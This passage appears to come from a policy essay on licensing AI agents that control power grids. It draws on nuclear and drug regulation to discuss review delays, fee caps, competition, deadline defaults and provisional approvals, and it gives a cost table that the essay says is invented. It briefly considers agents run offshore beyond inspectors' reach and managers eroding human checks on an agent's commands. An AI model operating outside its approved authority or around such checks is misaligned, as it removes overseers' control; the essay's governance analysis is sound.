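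Guerra and Khlaaf are especially critical of using AI to write licensing documents. They argue that the purpose of a safety analysis is to help the people responsible for a plant understand its risks. If AI writes a convincing analysis with a subtle error, a reviewer may trust it too much, and checking it properly could take longer than writing it. They cite a METR experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower.

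That experiment used tools from early 2025, and some of the accuracy figures come from even older models. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the claim that it cannot save time looks out of date. The point about understanding still holds, and Bloomfield makes a similar one about safety cases for AI.

Nobody has yet built or run the newly permitted reactors, so no operating record can show whether the faster reviews missed anything. Some of the changes seem harmless. For example, an advisory committee can still find the same faults in a draft if lawyers are reading it at the same time. The fee caps are more worrying, because the agency may have to pay when an engineer wants another month on a difficult question. An approving body for AI should not lose money whenever its staff find something that needs more work.

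### What a delay is worth

The grid company can estimate whether a review is worth its cost. Suppose that step 3 would save $50,000 a day compared with step 2, and that a major blackout would cost $1 billion. A 90-day review costs $4.5 million in lost savings, so reviews are worthwhile if they prevent at least one blackout for about every 220 applications. These figures, like those below, are invented.

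| Decision | Savings lost per day | Length of review | Cost of delay | Cost of the accident | Accidents the review must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | $20,000 | 90 days | $1.8 million | $1 million | More than one per application, which is impossible |
| Step 3 | $50,000 | 90 days | $4.5 million | $1 billion | 1 in 220 |
| Step 3 | $50,000 | 14 days | $0.7 million | $1 billion | 1 in 1,400 |
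| An update at step 3 | $2,000 | 90 days | $0.18 million | $1 billion | 1 in 5,600 |

The last row matters because developers replace models often. While the body reviews an update, the company can normally keep using its current version. It loses only the benefit of the update, which may be small unless the update fixes a dangerous fault.

The calculation leaves out the cost of the review, and nobody knows how many accidents a review would prevent. The result would also be different in a hospital, where a delay could kill patients. But the calculation supports the most common reply to complaints about delay, which is to require approval only for high-stakes steps. The eighth premise seems to fail for step 1 and to hold for step 3 if the review takes weeks or a few months.

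Burdick and colleagues, at Idaho National Laboratory, propose something similar for reactors. Small reactors that met criteria set in advance could operate under a general license, without a separate application. The NRC would have three months to decide on a microreactor whose design it had already approved. The approving body for AI could issue a general license for agents that only advise, and keep full reviews for those that can cause a blackout.

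### Large firms and small ones

Licensing can also protect established companies from competition. A large AI developer can afford lawyers, safety specialists and months of testing, while a small one may run out of money before it is approved. The leading developer would also have a longer operating record. If its agent already runs twenty grids, it can show millions of commands issued without error, while a new rival has no record and cannot build one without a customer. Large companies may therefore support strict rules for reasons unrelated to safety.

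The body could reduce this advantage but probably not remove it. The NRC now charges advanced reactor applicants $148 an hour for some work, less than half its full rate. The body could also charge small developers less and give them free use of its grid simulator. It could let a newcomer's agent build up a record by proposing commands without sending them, as a new version of the approved agent would. Grid companies might resist the extra work, so the body might have to make it a condition of their licenses.

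Common-cause failure is another reason to help newcomers. If licensing left only one supplier, a single flaw could cause many systems to fail at once, which is part of the danger licensing is supposed to prevent.

### Unlicensed agents and informal authority

Another objection is that strict rules would affect only the people who obey them. Developers abroad could ignore an American approval body, and anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without asking its developer.

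This is less of a problem for the grid than it sounds. The grid company holds the license, which controls the connection between an agent and the switches. An inspector can find a control room and check what is connected to it, wherever the model was developed. An open-weight model even has an advantage, because the company can keep the approved version for as long as it likes.

The objection is much stronger for an agent that works through a web browser. Someone could run one from a rented server in another country, and no inspector would know where to look. Licensing would then put law-abiding businesses at a disadvantage without stopping the most dangerous uses. The licensing body could still control access to particular systems, for instance by requiring banks to refuse large payments from unlicensed agents, but this would not protect anyone else the agent could reach.

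Foreign grid companies might also adopt agents sooner and gain from lower costs. If the foreign regulator is competent, the body could use its findings, as the NRC did with the Canadian regulator's. If another country approves everything, the body can at least learn from what goes wrong there.

Informal increases in authority are harder to prevent. Suppose controllers at step 2 spend 20 seconds on each of 720 commands a day, which takes four hours a day, or about 1,460 hours over a year's wait for step 3. A manager under pressure to save money might tell them to spend five seconds instead, or buy a tool that confirms routine commands automatically.

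A slow approval process makes this more tempting, so stricter approval rules could make the control room less careful. Logging how long controllers take would catch some of it. Giving the company a quick, legal way to try a small increase might help more. A provisional approval could let the agent move 10 megawatts at a time for six weeks, then expire unless the company had sent in its results. The provisional limit has to stay small, or the company will rearrange its staff around it and become difficult to refuse.

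### When the time runs out

A deadline means little unless everyone knows what happens when the body misses it. If a missed deadline counts as a refusal, the body can stop an agent by doing nothing, and it never has to give a reason that the company could challenge. If it counts as approval, the company gains by submitting a confusing application and answering questions slowly. A government that wanted weaker control could also cut the body's staff so that applications go through by default. A careful body short of time might refuse everything just before the deadline.

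Even a deadline without automatic approval can affect safety. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in 2008 that drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The agency disputed some of the data, and difficult drugs may take longer to review. But the finding is a reason to let the body extend a deadline if it publicly explains why.

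Drug regulation also shows that one system can use both defaults. A company can generally begin testing a new drug in people 30 days after it applies, unless the agency objects, but it cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it, however long that takes. A trial exposes few people, and doctors watch them closely, whereas a drug on the market may reach millions.

The approving body could divide its decisions in the same way.

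| Request | Deadline | If the body misses it |
|---|---|---|
| A six-week trial at 10 megawatts, within tested limits | 30 days | The trial may begin. |
| Renewal of existing authority, with no change to the agent | 60 days | The old license continues until the body decides. |
| An update to the model at step 3 | 60 days | The old version keeps its authority, and the new one may run at step 2. |
| Line switching, or more than 200 megawatts an hour | 90 days | No new authority. The body refunds the fee, publishes its reasons and decides within another 30 days. |
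| Running the whole grid | None | No new authority. |

The second row follows a rule for reactors. If an owner applies for renewal at least five years before its license expires, the old license stays in force until the NRC decides. For the agent, the same rule should apply only if the company has met its operating limits and the body has no new reason to doubt the model.

The approval body could still miss the deadline in the fourth row twice. The company could then ask a court to order a decision. The court should not be able to grant the authority itself, because a judge can tell whether the body is late more easily than whether the grid would survive the agent's worst mistake.
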